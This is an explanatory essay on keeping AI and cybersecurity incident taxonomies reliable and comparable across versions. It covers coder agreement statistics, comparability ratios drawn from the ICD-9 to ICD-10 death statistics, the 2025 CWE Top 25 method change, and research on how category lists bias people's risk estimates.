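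The numbering has been less stable than the categories. In the April 2025 version of the paper, subdomain 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons, and 4.3 is fraud. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, on the project's website, reverses the two. An analyst who combines records from both versions by number alone will file scams as cyberattacks, and software will not report an error because both numbers exist in each version.

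### Measuring whether coders agree

A new category is of little use if two people who read the same report classify it differently. The simplest test is to have both code the same cases separately and count how often they agree. But they will sometimes agree by luck, especially if there are few categories. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

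It is 1 if the coders always agree, 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that.

Suppose two coders sort 100 incidents into two categories, and each coder puts half of the incidents in each category. They would agree by chance on 0.5² + 0.5² = 50% of incidents. If they agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

Now the maintainers split both categories in two, and the coders put 40%, 10%, 30% and 20% of the cases in the four new categories. Chance agreement falls to 0.4² + 0.1² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 30%. The coders agree on 70% of cases, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.57. Agreement has fallen by ten percentage points, but kappa has hardly changed because the coders are now less likely to agree by chance.

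The maintainers can learn more by looking at the disagreements themselves. If the cases are the same and the coders have not changed their minds about the old categories, 20 of the 30 disagreements existed before the split and only ten came from it. The boundary between the two old categories would then need more work than the new boundaries.

Researchers often describe kappa with a scale by Landis and Koch, which *SoK* (2026), a study of incident response in cybersecurity, also uses. On this scale, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and above 0.80 "almost perfect". These cutoffs are conventions, and whether 0.60 is good enough depends on how people will use the codes. A regulator who fines companies based on a category should want a higher kappa than a researcher looking for patterns.

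Kappa can also be low when one category is very common. If two coders each decide that 95% of incidents had no attacker, they will agree by chance in 90.5% of cases. Actual agreement of 95% then gives a kappa of only 0.47. This reflects disagreement about many of the cases with an attacker, but it doesn't mean that most of the codes are unreliable.

Small samples add further uncertainty. With 100 cases, either value in the invented trial could easily be off by 0.1, so a fall from 0.60 to 0.57 is not good evidence of a real change. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) reports an even less certain result. It compares experts' ranking of risks with one based on incidents, using a version of kappa that penalizes near misses less. Kappa is 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the two rankings might agree no better than chance.

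### Agreement on real incidents

People classify incidents most reliably when they have inside information and clear rules. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted failures of an AI service into four root causes. Two engineers first tested a draft rulebook on about a fifth of the cases and revised it where they disagreed. A later check of agreement on 31 cases gave a kappa of 0.89. These were technical failures in a running service, and people who classify incidents from newspaper stories can't expect to do as well.

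*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports perfect agreement between two coders (a kappa of 1.00) on its classes of AI failure, but from only 20 incidents. Two coders with a true agreement rate of 87% would still agree on all 20 about once in 16 attempts. The second coder wrote a work that the paper cites, and may have thought about the subject in similar ways to the first. In two of the cases, an AI system made up legal advice or citations, which could count as a model error or as a legal liability. Both coders classified these cases by consequence. A coder without that habit might well have chosen the error, so the definitions should include the rule of classifying by consequence.

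Mengesha and colleagues tested people and a language model on public incident reports. The coders decided whether each incident matched a question, such as how many people self-driving cars had injured, rather than assigning it a category from a taxonomy. They judged whether the incident involved the right kind of person or system and whether it involved the right kind of harm. A full match needed both. The table shows the average kappa.

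| Topic and decision | Between people | Between model and people |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars: right subject | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Self-driving cars: right harm | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Self-driving cars: full match | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Chatbots: right subject | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Chatbots: right harm | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Chatbots: full match | 0.68 | 0.81 |

Counting only full matches, the model agreed with the human coders more than they agreed with one another. But the test had only three human coders for cars and four for chatbots, and the researchers call it a sanity check. One chatbot coder agreed perfectly with the model, perhaps because they had seen its answers. Excluding that pair would lower the model's average agreement from 0.81 to about 0.75, still above the 0.68 between people.

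The model was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, and it coded each topic only once. Current models are far more capable, so its mistakes are a poor guide to the mistakes they would make. The human figures are more likely to stay relevant. People reached only 0.56 and 0.68 on a yes-or-no question about a topic they knew in advance, and choosing among 24 subdomains is harder.

Language models could make it practical to recode a whole database whenever its categories change. Before relying on one, the maintainers should have at least two people code a sample to measure how much people disagree, then compare the model's codes with theirs in each category. The sample should include new kinds of failure, because a model that does well on familiar cases may still put every unfamiliar one in the nearest old category. Agreement between the model and the coders doesn't prove that the codes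 are right, since the same misleading article can lead both to the same mistake.

The MIT repository has no such check on its updates. Since version 2, a single author has coded each new batch and taken unclear cases to the rest of the team. This is quick and probably fairly consistent, but nobody can calculate a kappa without a second set of codes.

### What to do with "other"

Every incident taxonomy needs somewhere to put cases that don't fit. Thirteen of the OECD's 29 questions have "other" as a possible answer, with space to explain. Cases marked "other" are the best place to look for new kinds of failure, but only if "other" always means the same thing.

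In the MIT repository's taxonomy of causes, coders record whether a human or an AI system caused each risk, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after the system came into use. They choose "other" if the source doesn't specify, if the risk fits more than one answer, or if it fits none. In version 3, they chose "other" for 20% of the risks when recording who or what caused them, 31% for intent and 25% for timing. These figures combine all three reasons for choosing "other", so they don't show whether a category is missing.

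Maintainers should therefore offer three codes: "unknown", "more than one" and "none of these". Many cases under "unknown" mean that the reports are poor. Many under "more than one" suggest that the categories overlap or that coders should be allowed several answers. Only "none of these" points to a gap in the taxonomy. The maintainers can then work through it as follows:

1. Keep the original account of every case, along with a sentence from the coder on why nothing fitted. A later reader cannot recode a case from the word "other".
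2. Review the cases at fixed intervals, such as every six months, and earlier if "none of these" exceeds, say, 5% of new cases.
3. Look for groups of cases with something in common, and search the existing categories for similar ones. Coders dislike "other" and will often have forced early cases into the nearest category.
4. Draft a definition and have two people test it on the group, mixed with cases that should stay where they are.
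5. Recode the cases that fit, and keep the old code with the date of the change.

*Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) develops a way to link new reports automatically to incidents already in the database, and similar methods could suggest groups of related incidents. These methods should compare incidents rather than articles, or ten articles about the same crash will look like a trend. People still have to read the cases, because two reports can describe unrelated failures in the same words.

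Suppose a database with only one "other" code has 60 cases under it at its first review. The reviewers find that 25 have too little information to classify, 10 fit two categories, and 9 belong in a category the coder overlooked. Of the remaining 16, 11 involve agents from different companies reacting to one another, and 5 have nothing in common. The reviewers also search the cases filed under "lack of capability or robustness" and find 14 more like the 11.

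The new category would start with 25 cases, more than half of them from outside "other". If the coders agree reasonably well on the definition, the maintainers can publish it as provisional. "Lack of capability or robustness" would lose 14 cases, and anyone who charts it needs to know that the drop reflects reclassification, not more reliable AI systems. The 5 unrelated cases stay under "none of these" until the next review, when there may be others like them.

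## Keeping counts comparable when the categories change

To tell whether failures from "lack of capability or robustness" are becoming more common, researchers need last year's cases counted under this year's rules. A note on a chart can only explain why the category lost 14 cases in the invented incident database. Government statisticians have the same problem with causes of death. They have switched to a revised list about once a decade since 1900, but still have to report whether more people are dying of pneumonia. Their methods also work for AI taxonomies, although attacks on AI systems change faster than diseases do.

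### Four kinds of link between old and new categories

How well a crosswalk converts old counts depends on how many categories there are at each end of a link.

| Link | Usual cause | Example | Converting old counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | A new code for the same thing | T1562.004, tampering with a firewall, became T1686 | Exact |
| Many-to-one | A merge | T1562 and two of its sub-techniques became T1685 | Exact, once analysts remove double counts |
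| One-to-many | A split | Defense Evasion became Stealth and Defense Impairment | Needs recoding or estimated shares |
| Many-to-many | Several boundaries move at once | Maintainers redraw the line between data leaks and tool misuse | Needs recoding or estimated shares for every category involved |

A one-to-one link between an old category and a new one is exact only if the definition stayed the same. Merged categories are nearly as easy to compare, but a company has to check its records for cases that had both old codes, because the two totals don't show the overlap.

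Counts are harder to compare when a category is split, because the old total doesn't show how many cases belong in each new category. If a company logged 400 cases under a category that was later split in two, it can recode all 400, or recode a random sample of 100 and estimate the shares. If 60 of the 100 belong in the first new category, about 240 of the 400 probably do.

If the company only needs a long series, analysts can do less work by combining the new categories' counts back into the old category, as with the 100 Defense Evasion alerts. But the chart then won't show the distinction that the split was meant to capture.

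When the links between old and new categories are many-to-many, counts can't be converted exactly in either direction. For example, if some data leaks are reclassified as tool misuse and some tool misuse as data leaks, adding up the new categories does not recover either of the old counts. Eurostat's *Implementing a regular revision cycle for the ISIC*, a paper by the EU's statistical office on classifying businesses, recommends more sophisticated methods for these cases, such as backcasting, which means recalculating the old series as if the new classification had already been in use. Eurostat notes that backcasting essentially requires someone to have already classified the same cases under both versions.

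### Deaths classified under two systems

Dual coding means classifying the same cases under both the old and new versions of a taxonomy. A category's comparability ratio is the number of these cases it contains under the new version divided by the number it contains under the old.

The United States used this method when it switched its cause-of-death statistics from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) in 1999. The number of categories rose from about 5,000 to about 8,000, and some of the rules for choosing between them also changed. For *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001) took death certificates from 1996, which already had ICD-9 codes, and classified them again under ICD-10. Their preliminary results covered 1,852,671 deaths, or 80% of the year's total.

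| Cause of death | Deaths under ICD-9 | Deaths under ICD-10 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza and pneumonia | 72,371 | 50,526 | 0.6982 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 19,121 | 29,707 | 1.5536 |

The final ratios for selected causes on the US CDC's *Comparability ratio* page range from 0.6974 to 1.5812.

The pneumonia count fell because ICD-10 broadened a rule for choosing between causes of death. A death certificate can list several conditions, but the main statistics count only the underlying cause, the one that started the chain of events. If a patient has a stroke, becomes bedridden and dies of pneumonia that was obviously a direct consequence of the stroke, the coder selects the stroke. ICD-9 had the same rule but applied it to far fewer conditions, so the switch to ICD-10 moved deaths from pneumonia to heart disease, stroke, cancer and other causes. The count for influenza alone hardly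 changed, with a ratio of 1.0088.

Recorded deaths from Alzheimer's disease rose when ICD-10 replaced ICD-9 because the category became wider. ICD-9 required a definitive diagnosis, and a death certificate that said "Alzheimer's-type dementia" was counted as presenile dementia. Under ICD-10, any mention of Alzheimer's is enough. About 95% of the increase came from deaths classified as presenile dementia under ICD-9.

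As the pneumonia case shows, a rule for choosing between categories can change the counts even if every definition stays the same. In an AI taxonomy, if maintainers told analysts to start recording injections that steal files by their cause instead of their result, the count for prompt injection would rise and the count for sensitive information disclosure would fall.

Statisticians use the ratio to adjust the last figures from the old system. The United States recorded 91,871 deaths from influenza and pneumonia in 1998 and, according to preliminary data, 63,686 in 1999, an apparent fall of 30.7%. Multiplying the 1998 figure by 0.6982 gives 64,144, so the real fall was about 0.7%. In Washington State, the same adjustment turned a large apparent fall into a rise of 56 deaths.

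The change from ICD-9 to ICD-10 also affected rankings. For 1996, it moved Alzheimer's disease from outside the ten leading causes of death to eighth, and chronic liver disease dropped out of the top ten.

Dual coding can also reveal a rule that maintainers may want to change. ICD-10 did not allow coders to assume that an unspecified vehicle was a motor vehicle, so they attributed 15% fewer deaths to motor vehicle accidents than under the previous revision. US statisticians then decided to count such accidents as motor vehicle accidents if they happened on a highway or road, which raised the ratio of the ICD-10 count to the previous count from 0.85 to 0.98.

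### The same method for AI incidents

Suppose a database has a category for data leaks involving AI, and its maintainers move leaks caused by agents into a new category. They classify a random sample of incidents under both the old and the new rules. The original category contains 80 of these incidents under the old rules and 60 under the new, so the comparability ratio is 60 / 80 = 0.75.

The database's published count last year was 400 leaks, which would have been about 400 × 0.75 = 300 under the new rules. This year's count, under the new rules, is 330. That is a rise of 10% from the adjusted count, but it looks like a fall of 17.5% from the published one. A manager who saw only the published counts might move staff away from a problem that is getting worse.

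However, the ratio comes from only 80 incidents, and another sample would have given a slightly different one. For a random sample, the method that Anderson and colleagues used comes down to this formula:

standard error = √(a(1 − R)² + bR² + c) / (a + b)

Here R is the ratio, a is the number of incidents in the category under both versions, b the number in it only under the old version, and c the number in it only under the new one. In the example, 60 incidents stayed, 20 left and none joined, so the standard error is √(60 × 0.25² + 20 × 0.75²) / 80, or about 0.048.

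The true ratio is therefore probably between 0.66 and 0.84, which puts last year's adjusted count between about 262 and 338. This year's count of 330 could be anything from a 2% fall to a 26% rise.

The yearly counts also vary by chance. Anderson and colleagues give a test that combines both kinds of error. In this example, the standard error is about 24 for last year's adjusted count and 18 for this year's count, which gives √(24² + 18²) = 30 for the difference. The rise of 30 is no larger than its standard error, so the database should report that the number of leaks may not have changed. The 17.5% fall still doesn't describe what happened, because most of it came from the new rules.

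The ratio shows only the net change. If 25 incidents had left the category and 5 had joined, the ratio would still be 0.75, but the standard error would be about 0.059. In the ICD study, kidney cancer had 9,521 deaths under both versions, a ratio of exactly 1, yet the published standard error of 0.0022 implies that roughly 220 deaths left the category and another 220 joined. A researcher studying individual patients would therefore have had a somewhat different group under each version.

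Maintainers must recode four times as many incidents to halve the standard error, so at some point it is simpler to recode them all. Recoding all 400 of last year's leaks would take about 133 hours at 20 minutes each, and would remove the sampling error from the count of incidents that leave the category. Maintainers would still have to search other categories for incidents that the new rules bring in.

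They should also choose the sample carefully. Anderson and colleagues left out most of the certificates that their software could not classify, which included many deaths from complications of surgery. They published no ratio if the study covered less than half the deaths in a category, and generally none if either count was below 20. An incident database that dual-coded only its clearest reports would have a worse problem, because new kinds of failure are often the least clear.

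The same people or software should apply both versions, since two coders can disagree even under the same rules. If people assigned the old codes and a language model assigns the new ones, the ratio will mix the change in rules with the change in coder. Coding errors can also distort the ratio. In the ICD study, the count of newborn deaths from bacterial sepsis fell by nearly 9%, mainly because of errors in the new software.

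A completely new category has no ratio, because its count under the old version is zero. The only way to extend its series into the past is to search the old cases for examples.

### Why a ratio goes out of date

A comparability ratio reflects the mix of cases in the sample. The ratio for Alzheimer's disease began to go out of date even before ICD-10 came into use. Between 1996 and 1998, deaths recorded under ICD-9 as Alzheimer's rose by 6%, from 21,397 to 22,725, but those recorded as presenile dementia rose by 32%, from 11,877 to 15,672. Since ICD-10 moves nearly all of the presenile dementia deaths into Alzheimer's disease, Anderson and colleagues estimated the ratio for 1998 by adding the two:

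(22,725 + 15,672) / 22,725 = 1.69

They thought the ratio could be as high as 1.8 or 1.9 for 1999. Applying the 1996 ratio of 1.5536 to the 1998 count would give about 35,300 deaths, some 3,100 fewer than the sum of the two categories. An analyst who compared that figure with the 1999 count would overstate the increase by thousands of deaths because the ratio was out of date.

The mix can change much faster in AI. In the sample of data leaks, 60 of the 80 incidents involved chatbots and stayed in the category, while the 20 that involved agents were moved out. Suppose the sample came from an earlier year, and agents caused half of last year's 400 leaks. The new category would then have had 200 leaks last year instead of the 300 estimated from the sample, and this year's 330 would be a rise of 65% instead of 10%.

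Analysts can avoid part of this error by converting each type of case separately. If they know how many of last year's leaks involved agents, they can keep all the chatbot leaks and remove all the agent leaks, so the changing mix no longer matters. This is another reason to record details such as the type of system in separate fields. If the old records lack them, the maintainers should sample cases from the last few months before the change and apply the resulting ratio only to those months.

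A ratio for the whole database may also be wrong for part of it. The CDC warns that its ratios may not suit figures for particular ages, races or sexes, because these groups tend to die of different causes. Similarly, a bank that uses AI agents heavily could not rely on a ratio calculated mostly from chatbot incidents at other companies.

### What happened to the CWE Top 25 in 2025

MITRE's annual CWE Top 25 ranks weaknesses by how often they cause published vulnerabilities and how severe those vulnerabilities are. The 2025 list used 39,080 CVE records. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) explains that, in earlier years, MITRE first converted the weaknesses in CVE records to a simplified set of 130. Analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database, which adds information to CVE records, usually chose weaknesses from this set. If a record cited a weakness outside it, MITRE counted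 the nearest broader weakness in the set, or dropped the citation if there was none. In 2025 MITRE instead counted the weaknesses that the records actually cited.

SecurityWeek (2025) reported that six entries joined the top 25 and six left. Ranks 1 to 25 come from MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), and ranks 26 to 40 come from MITRE's *2025 “On the Cusp”* (2025).

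| Weakness | Rank in 2024 | Rank in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Classic buffer overflow (CWE-120) | Not ranked | 11 |
| Stack-based buffer overflow (CWE-121) | Not ranked | 14 |
| Heap-based buffer overflow (CWE-122) | Not ranked | 16 |
| Improper access control (CWE-284) | Not ranked | 19 |
| Authorization bypass through a user-controlled key (CWE-639) | 30 | 24 |
| Allocation of resources without limits (CWE-770) | 26 | 25 |
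| Improper authentication (CWE-287) | 14 | 31 |
| Improper privilege management (CWE-269) | 15 | 29 |
| Memory buffer errors in general (CWE-119) | 20 | 39 |
| Hard-coded credentials (CWE-798) | 22 | 35 |
| Integer overflow (CWE-190) | 23 | 30 |
| Uncontrolled resource consumption (CWE-400) | 24 | 32 |

The first four entries had no rank before because of the old method. Buffer overflows are among the oldest mistakes in programming, so developers were already making them.

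MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) has the clearest figures for an entry that dropped off the list. Improper privilege management had 219 records in 2025. If MITRE had added the records of its more specific children, as in earlier years, the category would have had 633 and would probably have stayed in the top 25. One of these children, CWE-250 (unnecessary privileges), had 88 records. The comparability ratio is 219 / 633, or 0.35.

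MITRE excludes integer overflow from the entries that may have lost records in this way. It still fell from 23rd in 2024 to 30th in 2025, but six of the entries above it in 2025 had no rank in 2024. Without those six it would have been 24th, so they could account for most of its fall, although this simple count ignores where their records would have gone under the old method.

The share of top 25 citations that went to certain broad entries, which MITRE discourages analysts from citing, fell from 10% to 5%. MITRE found a reduction even when it converted the records in the old way, so the new method does not fully explain the fall. It gives the departure of CWE-119 and CWE-400 from the list as the best example. Those two would apparently have left under the old method too, perhaps because the organisations that publish CVE records are choosing more precise entries. More precise records would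 be an improvement, but they would not mean that developers are making fewer mistakes.

At the same time, MITRE removed the broader parent weaknesses that one organisation, which publishes a great many records, had often cited alongside specific ones. The share of records with a weakness chosen by the publishing organisation also rose, from 53% to 67%. Missing authorization, one of the ordinary weaknesses in CWE's AI view, rose from ninth to fourth, but readers cannot tell how much of that rise came from real vulnerabilities.

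MITRE could have answered much of this by publishing a second list that ranked the 2025 records in the old way. Each specific weakness maps to one broader weakness, so a program can do the conversion exactly. Converting older records to specific weaknesses would be harder, because some cite only a broad one. MITRE's *2024 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2024) also describes a new method, after which only three weaknesses kept their previous rank. A second list would therefore have been especially helpful, since anyone following the rankings from 2023 to 2025 has to deal with two breaks.

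The scores are even harder to compare than the ranks. MITRE calculates each one as follows:

frequency = (count − lowest count) / (highest count − lowest count)

score = frequency × severity × 100

It scales severity the same way, between the lowest and highest averages. Suppose a weakness has 1,000 records, the most common weakness has 5,000 and the rarest has almost none. The first weakness then has a scaled frequency of about 0.20. If the most common weakness has 8,000 records the next year and nothing else changes, that frequency falls to about 0.125 and the score drops by more than a third, even though the first weakness still has 1,000 records.

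The new method has a clear advantage for AI because it counts a prompt injection flaw filed under CWE-1427 as its own category. Under the old method, MITRE would have counted the flaw towards its parent, command injection, unless the simplified set had included the new entry. Records filed under CWE-1427 are still far too rare to affect the list, and a rank based on so few would mean little. In a smaller ranking of weaknesses that attackers are known to have exploited, MITRE (2025) found that a single record could change the order after tenth place, and stopped the list there.

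### What to publish with a new version

The UN Statistics Division considers comparability over time essential to any statistical classification. Its *Best Practice Guidelines for Developing International Statistical Classifications* (2022) require crosswalks between successive versions, although a classification can be recognized as an international standard without one.

The crosswalk for ISIC, the UN's classification of economic activities, is a good model. According to UNSD's *Technical Note on the ISIC, Rev. 4* (2024), the crosswalk connects every class in the old version to at least one in the new version, and vice versa. Each link has a label for the type of change and, where necessary, a description of what moved. The crosswalk also includes classes that did not change, which lets a program distinguish them from classes that somebody forgot to include.

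Such labels would make CWE's release notes more useful. An analyst who keeps yearly totals needs to know which of the many major changes in version 5.0 altered what an entry covers. Adding a field to the record doesn't affect the count, but adding even one sentence to the definition might.

A crosswalk is easier to use if software can read it. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *ATT&CK Sync* provides logs of the changes between versions of ATT&CK, in a format that companies can combine with their own records. The logs are cumulative, so a company that has skipped three releases can get all the changes in one file. A program can then update the one-to-one links and merges, and list the splits that staff have to review.

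Publishing the dual-coded cases is even more useful than publishing the ratios. CDC released a public file with the ICD-9 and ICD-10 codes for the 1996 deaths, so researchers could calculate ratios for the groups they were studying. Public incident databases could easily do the same. Databases that rely on confidential reports would have to be more careful. Eurostat warns that very detailed dual-coded figures can reveal information about individual respondents.

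All this work limits how often maintainers can change their categories. In 2023 a UN committee recommended revising ISIC every five years, but several countries objected. Eurostat suggested ten years, with a midway update that would only add notes on where new activities belong. AI taxonomies can't keep the same categories for ten years, but their maintainers could publish monthly notes on where to file new attacks, and dual-code a separate sample for each batch of splits and merges.

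Even a well-planned change leaves users on different versions for a while. EU countries are adopting a revised classification of businesses in their main business statistics for 2025, but in national accounts only for 2028. For some statistics, countries will report figures under both versions for a time, and Eurostat plans to publish parallel data sets for many others.

Version 4.21 of CWE, released in parallel with 5.0, keeps older programs working, and CWE plans further releases in the same format. But 4.21 updates the same content as 5.0, so it doesn't preserve the old categories for people who want to continue a series of counts.

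An AI incident database could combine the two approaches by keeping the old format available and classifying new incidents under both versions for six months. If the crosswalk shows which categories did not change, staff need to classify incidents twice only where cases might have moved. The old and new counts would then overlap for half a year, and the maintainers could calculate the ratio between them from current attacks instead of old ones.

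## How categories steer defenders' attention

Few security teams can plan from a database's counts alone, even if those counts are comparable from year to year. Most teams have seen few attacks on their own AI systems, so they must estimate which attacks are likely, often while consulting a published list of categories. Psychologists have found since the 1970s that such estimates depend partly on how the list divides the possibilities. When maintainers split, merge or omit a category, they may therefore change how much attention defenders give an attack, even if attackers do nothing differently.

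### What people overlook when a list is incomplete

In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this with a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. The failure was a car that would not start. They describe the experiment in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

One group of college students saw the full tree, which had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. They estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused. Two other groups did the same with trees that were missing three branches. The instructions warned every group that the named branches probably did not cover all possibilities.

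People with an incomplete tree could have compensated by giving "other" a larger share. Students with the full tree attributed 39% of failures to the starting system, the ignition and mischief combined, and 8% to other problems. Without those three branches, "other" should have received about 47%.

| Who saw the incomplete tree | Branches removed | Share "other" should have received | Share it received |
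|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 car mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The students spread most of the missing share over the branches they could see. The first group, for example, gave the battery a 43% share, while students with the full tree gave it 26%.

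The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, which seems a little harsh. Compared with people who saw the full tree, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing branches' share to "other", while the students with the same branches removed moved only 16%. Sixteen mechanics are too few to settle the matter, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully.

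The expected shares came from other people's estimates, not from repair records, so the experiment shows that people answer inconsistently but not which group was closer to the truth.

In a second experiment, people who saw an incomplete tree also thought a starting failure of any kind was less likely. If the same happens with AI risks, a team whose list has no entry for attacks through agents will underestimate those attacks and may also overestimate how safe its systems are overall. This is another reason to publish a provisional category early.

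### Why a divided risk looks larger

Splitting a category can draw more attention to it. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, reprinted 2012) found that people thought a branch was more important when they saw it split into two.

In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler argued that this effect occurs because people judge the description of an event rather than the event itself. For example, people give a higher probability to a death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to a death from "natural causes", although the two descriptions cover the same deaths. Spelling out the alternatives to an event makes the event itself seem less likely.

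The effect appears even when people can't take the extra detail as a hint. A researcher's mention of cancer might suggest that cancer is common, so Tversky and Koehler ran a test in which the detail was random. They asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples had that many children. The average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

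In a real taxonomy, however, the number of entries on a topic can be a reasonable hint of how much practitioners worry about it. If OWASP's members vote for two entries about agents, many practitioners probably worry about agents. The hint is weaker in ATLAS, where 14 agent entries came from a single project with Zenity.

Tversky and Koehler also found that the effect was stronger when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies. A maintainer who surveys users should therefore ask how many of the next 100 incidents will involve an agent, rather than how likely the next incident is to involve one. This may reduce the bias but won't remove it, since participants in the fault-tree experiment were asked about 100 failures and still showed a large effect.

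The theory implies that people's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below that in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. This challenges the theory's account of how people turn evidence into numbers more than it challenges the finding that describing an event in more detail makes it seem more likely.

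### The pull towards equal shares

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, reported five studies in which people's probability estimates were biased towards an equal share for each event listed. They suggest that people start by giving each event the same chance and then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. Other explanations, such as named events being easier to recall or participants guessing what the researchers wanted, could not fully account for the results.

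*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* describes a simple model of this kind, which combines a person's support for an event with a starting belief that favours no event. For a taxonomy, the model can take this form:

judged share = λ × (categories held / all categories) + (1 − λ) × share in the evidence

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1. At 0, people follow the evidence and ignore how the list is divided. At 1, they give every category the same share regardless of the evidence.

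Suppose agents account for 30% of the attacks in the evidence and have one category out of five. With λ = 0.4, people will judge their share to be 0.4 × 1/5 + 0.6 × 30% = 26%. If the maintainers split that category into three, agents have three categories out of seven, and the judged share becomes 0.4 × 3/7 + 0.6 × 30% = 35%. The other four categories fall from 74% to 65% between them, although nothing about those attacks has changed. These figures are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on λ:

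| λ | One category of five | Three categories of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 28% | 33% |
| 0.4 | 26% | 35% |
| 1 | 20% | 43% |

With λ = 0.4, the split turned a four-percentage-point underestimate of agent attacks into a five-point overestimate. Two categories out of six would have produced the closest estimate, 31%. But choosing the number of categories to improve these estimates would be a mistake, because analysts also need categories that match the available defences.

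### How strong the pull is

*Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated four studies from 2003 with 603 Americans, and its results give some idea of realistic values for λ. About half of the participants answered questions worded to suggest two possibilities, such as whether Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week. The rest answered questions worded to suggest more than two, such as whether the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. The two questions mean the same thing, but dividing the probability equally among the suggested possibilities would give Sunday a chance of 1/2 in the first wording and 1/7 in the second.

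The average answers were 31.9% and 26.7%. Dividing the difference between the answers by the difference between the equal shares gives a rough estimate of λ, here 5.3 / 35.7 = 0.15. The same calculation works for the other questions.

| Question | Equal shares under the two wordings | Average answers | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 1/2 and 1/7 | 31.9% and 26.7% | 0.15 |
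| A sports result | 1/2 and 1/7 | 27.7% and 25.1% | 0.08 |
| A business result | 1/2 and 1/30 | 19.8% and 18.0% | 0.04 |
| The hottest day is one of five particular days | 1/2 and 5/7 | 56.8% and 66.9% | 0.47 |
| An applicant gets a job | 1/2 and 1/10 | 59.9% and 47.5% | 0.31 |

The difference on the business question could easily be chance, and the one on the sports question is borderline. The simple average of the five estimates is about 0.2, so the 0.4 in the agent example is on the high side. Most of the effects were also smaller than in the original studies.

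However, a printed taxonomy might influence people more than a change of wording does. On the Sunday question, about a third of the people who saw the two-way wording still answered close to 1/7, probably because they thought of the seven days anyway. If so, the estimate of λ would be too low for people who have different lists in front of them.

The more attacks analysts know about, the less the choice of categories should sway their estimates. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* explains this with a model in which people combine the examples they remember with a starting assumption that every option is equally common. In a simple version, an analyst adds one imaginary attack to each category before calculating the shares. Suppose the analyst remembers ten attacks, three of them on agents. If one of five categories covers agents, the estimated share of attacks on agents is (3 + 1) / (10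 + 5) = 27%. If that category is split into three, making seven in total, the estimate rises to (3 + 3) / (10 + 7) = 35%.

An analyst who remembers 100 attacks, 30 of them on agents, would estimate the share of attacks on agents at 29.5% with the first list and 30.8% with the second. How maintainers divide the categories should therefore matter most for new types of attack, because hardly anyone has seen enough of them to correct the impression the list gives.

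### From estimates to budgets

A few experiments resemble a security manager's decisions more closely. *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories* describes one in which graduate students divided imaginary financial aid among families with different incomes. Some students saw five brackets up to $75,000 a year and one above it, while others saw one bracket up to that amount and five above it. Splitting the money equally between brackets would give families below $75,000 about 83% of it on the first list and 17% on the second. The paper presents the experiment as an example of how people compromise between their own preferences and a tendency to divide equally.

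Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found that grouping affected how people divided money between beneficiaries, but had less effect on people with relevant experience or strong preferences. *How Psychological Framing Affects Economic Market Prices in the Lab and Field*, a 2013 study described by The Journalist's Resource, found that framing also affected prices in prediction markets, where people trade on their estimates.

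But changing people's estimates does not always change what they do. In one of the studies that Ding and Feldman repeated, participants chose between a certain payment and a larger, uncertain one. In the original, 23% chose the uncertain payment when the wording suggested two possibilities, and 11% did when it suggested more. In the replication, the figures were 21% and 24%, so the effect disappeared.

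Setting a defence budget resembles these experiments even less. Several people usually decide it together, and they have to consider existing contracts, legal duties and the price of each defence. A manager may also spend a lot on a rare attack because it would be ruinous, or little on a common one because a cheap filter stops it. These factors could all weaken the categories' influence on spending.

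Budgeting could strengthen a taxonomy's influence on defenders' attention. If a manager gives each of the taxonomy's headings its own line in a budget spreadsheet, someone will argue for each heading's share of the money, and the lines may stay in the spreadsheet for years.

The laboratory results are therefore good evidence that categories influence estimates but only weak evidence that they influence spending. Researchers could learn more from MITRE's split of Defense Evasion. They could count the rules companies wrote for detecting disabled security tools before and after adopting the new categories, and compare the change with that at companies that adopted them later. If the early adopters wrote more such rules while attacks stayed about the same, the split probably redirected their effort.

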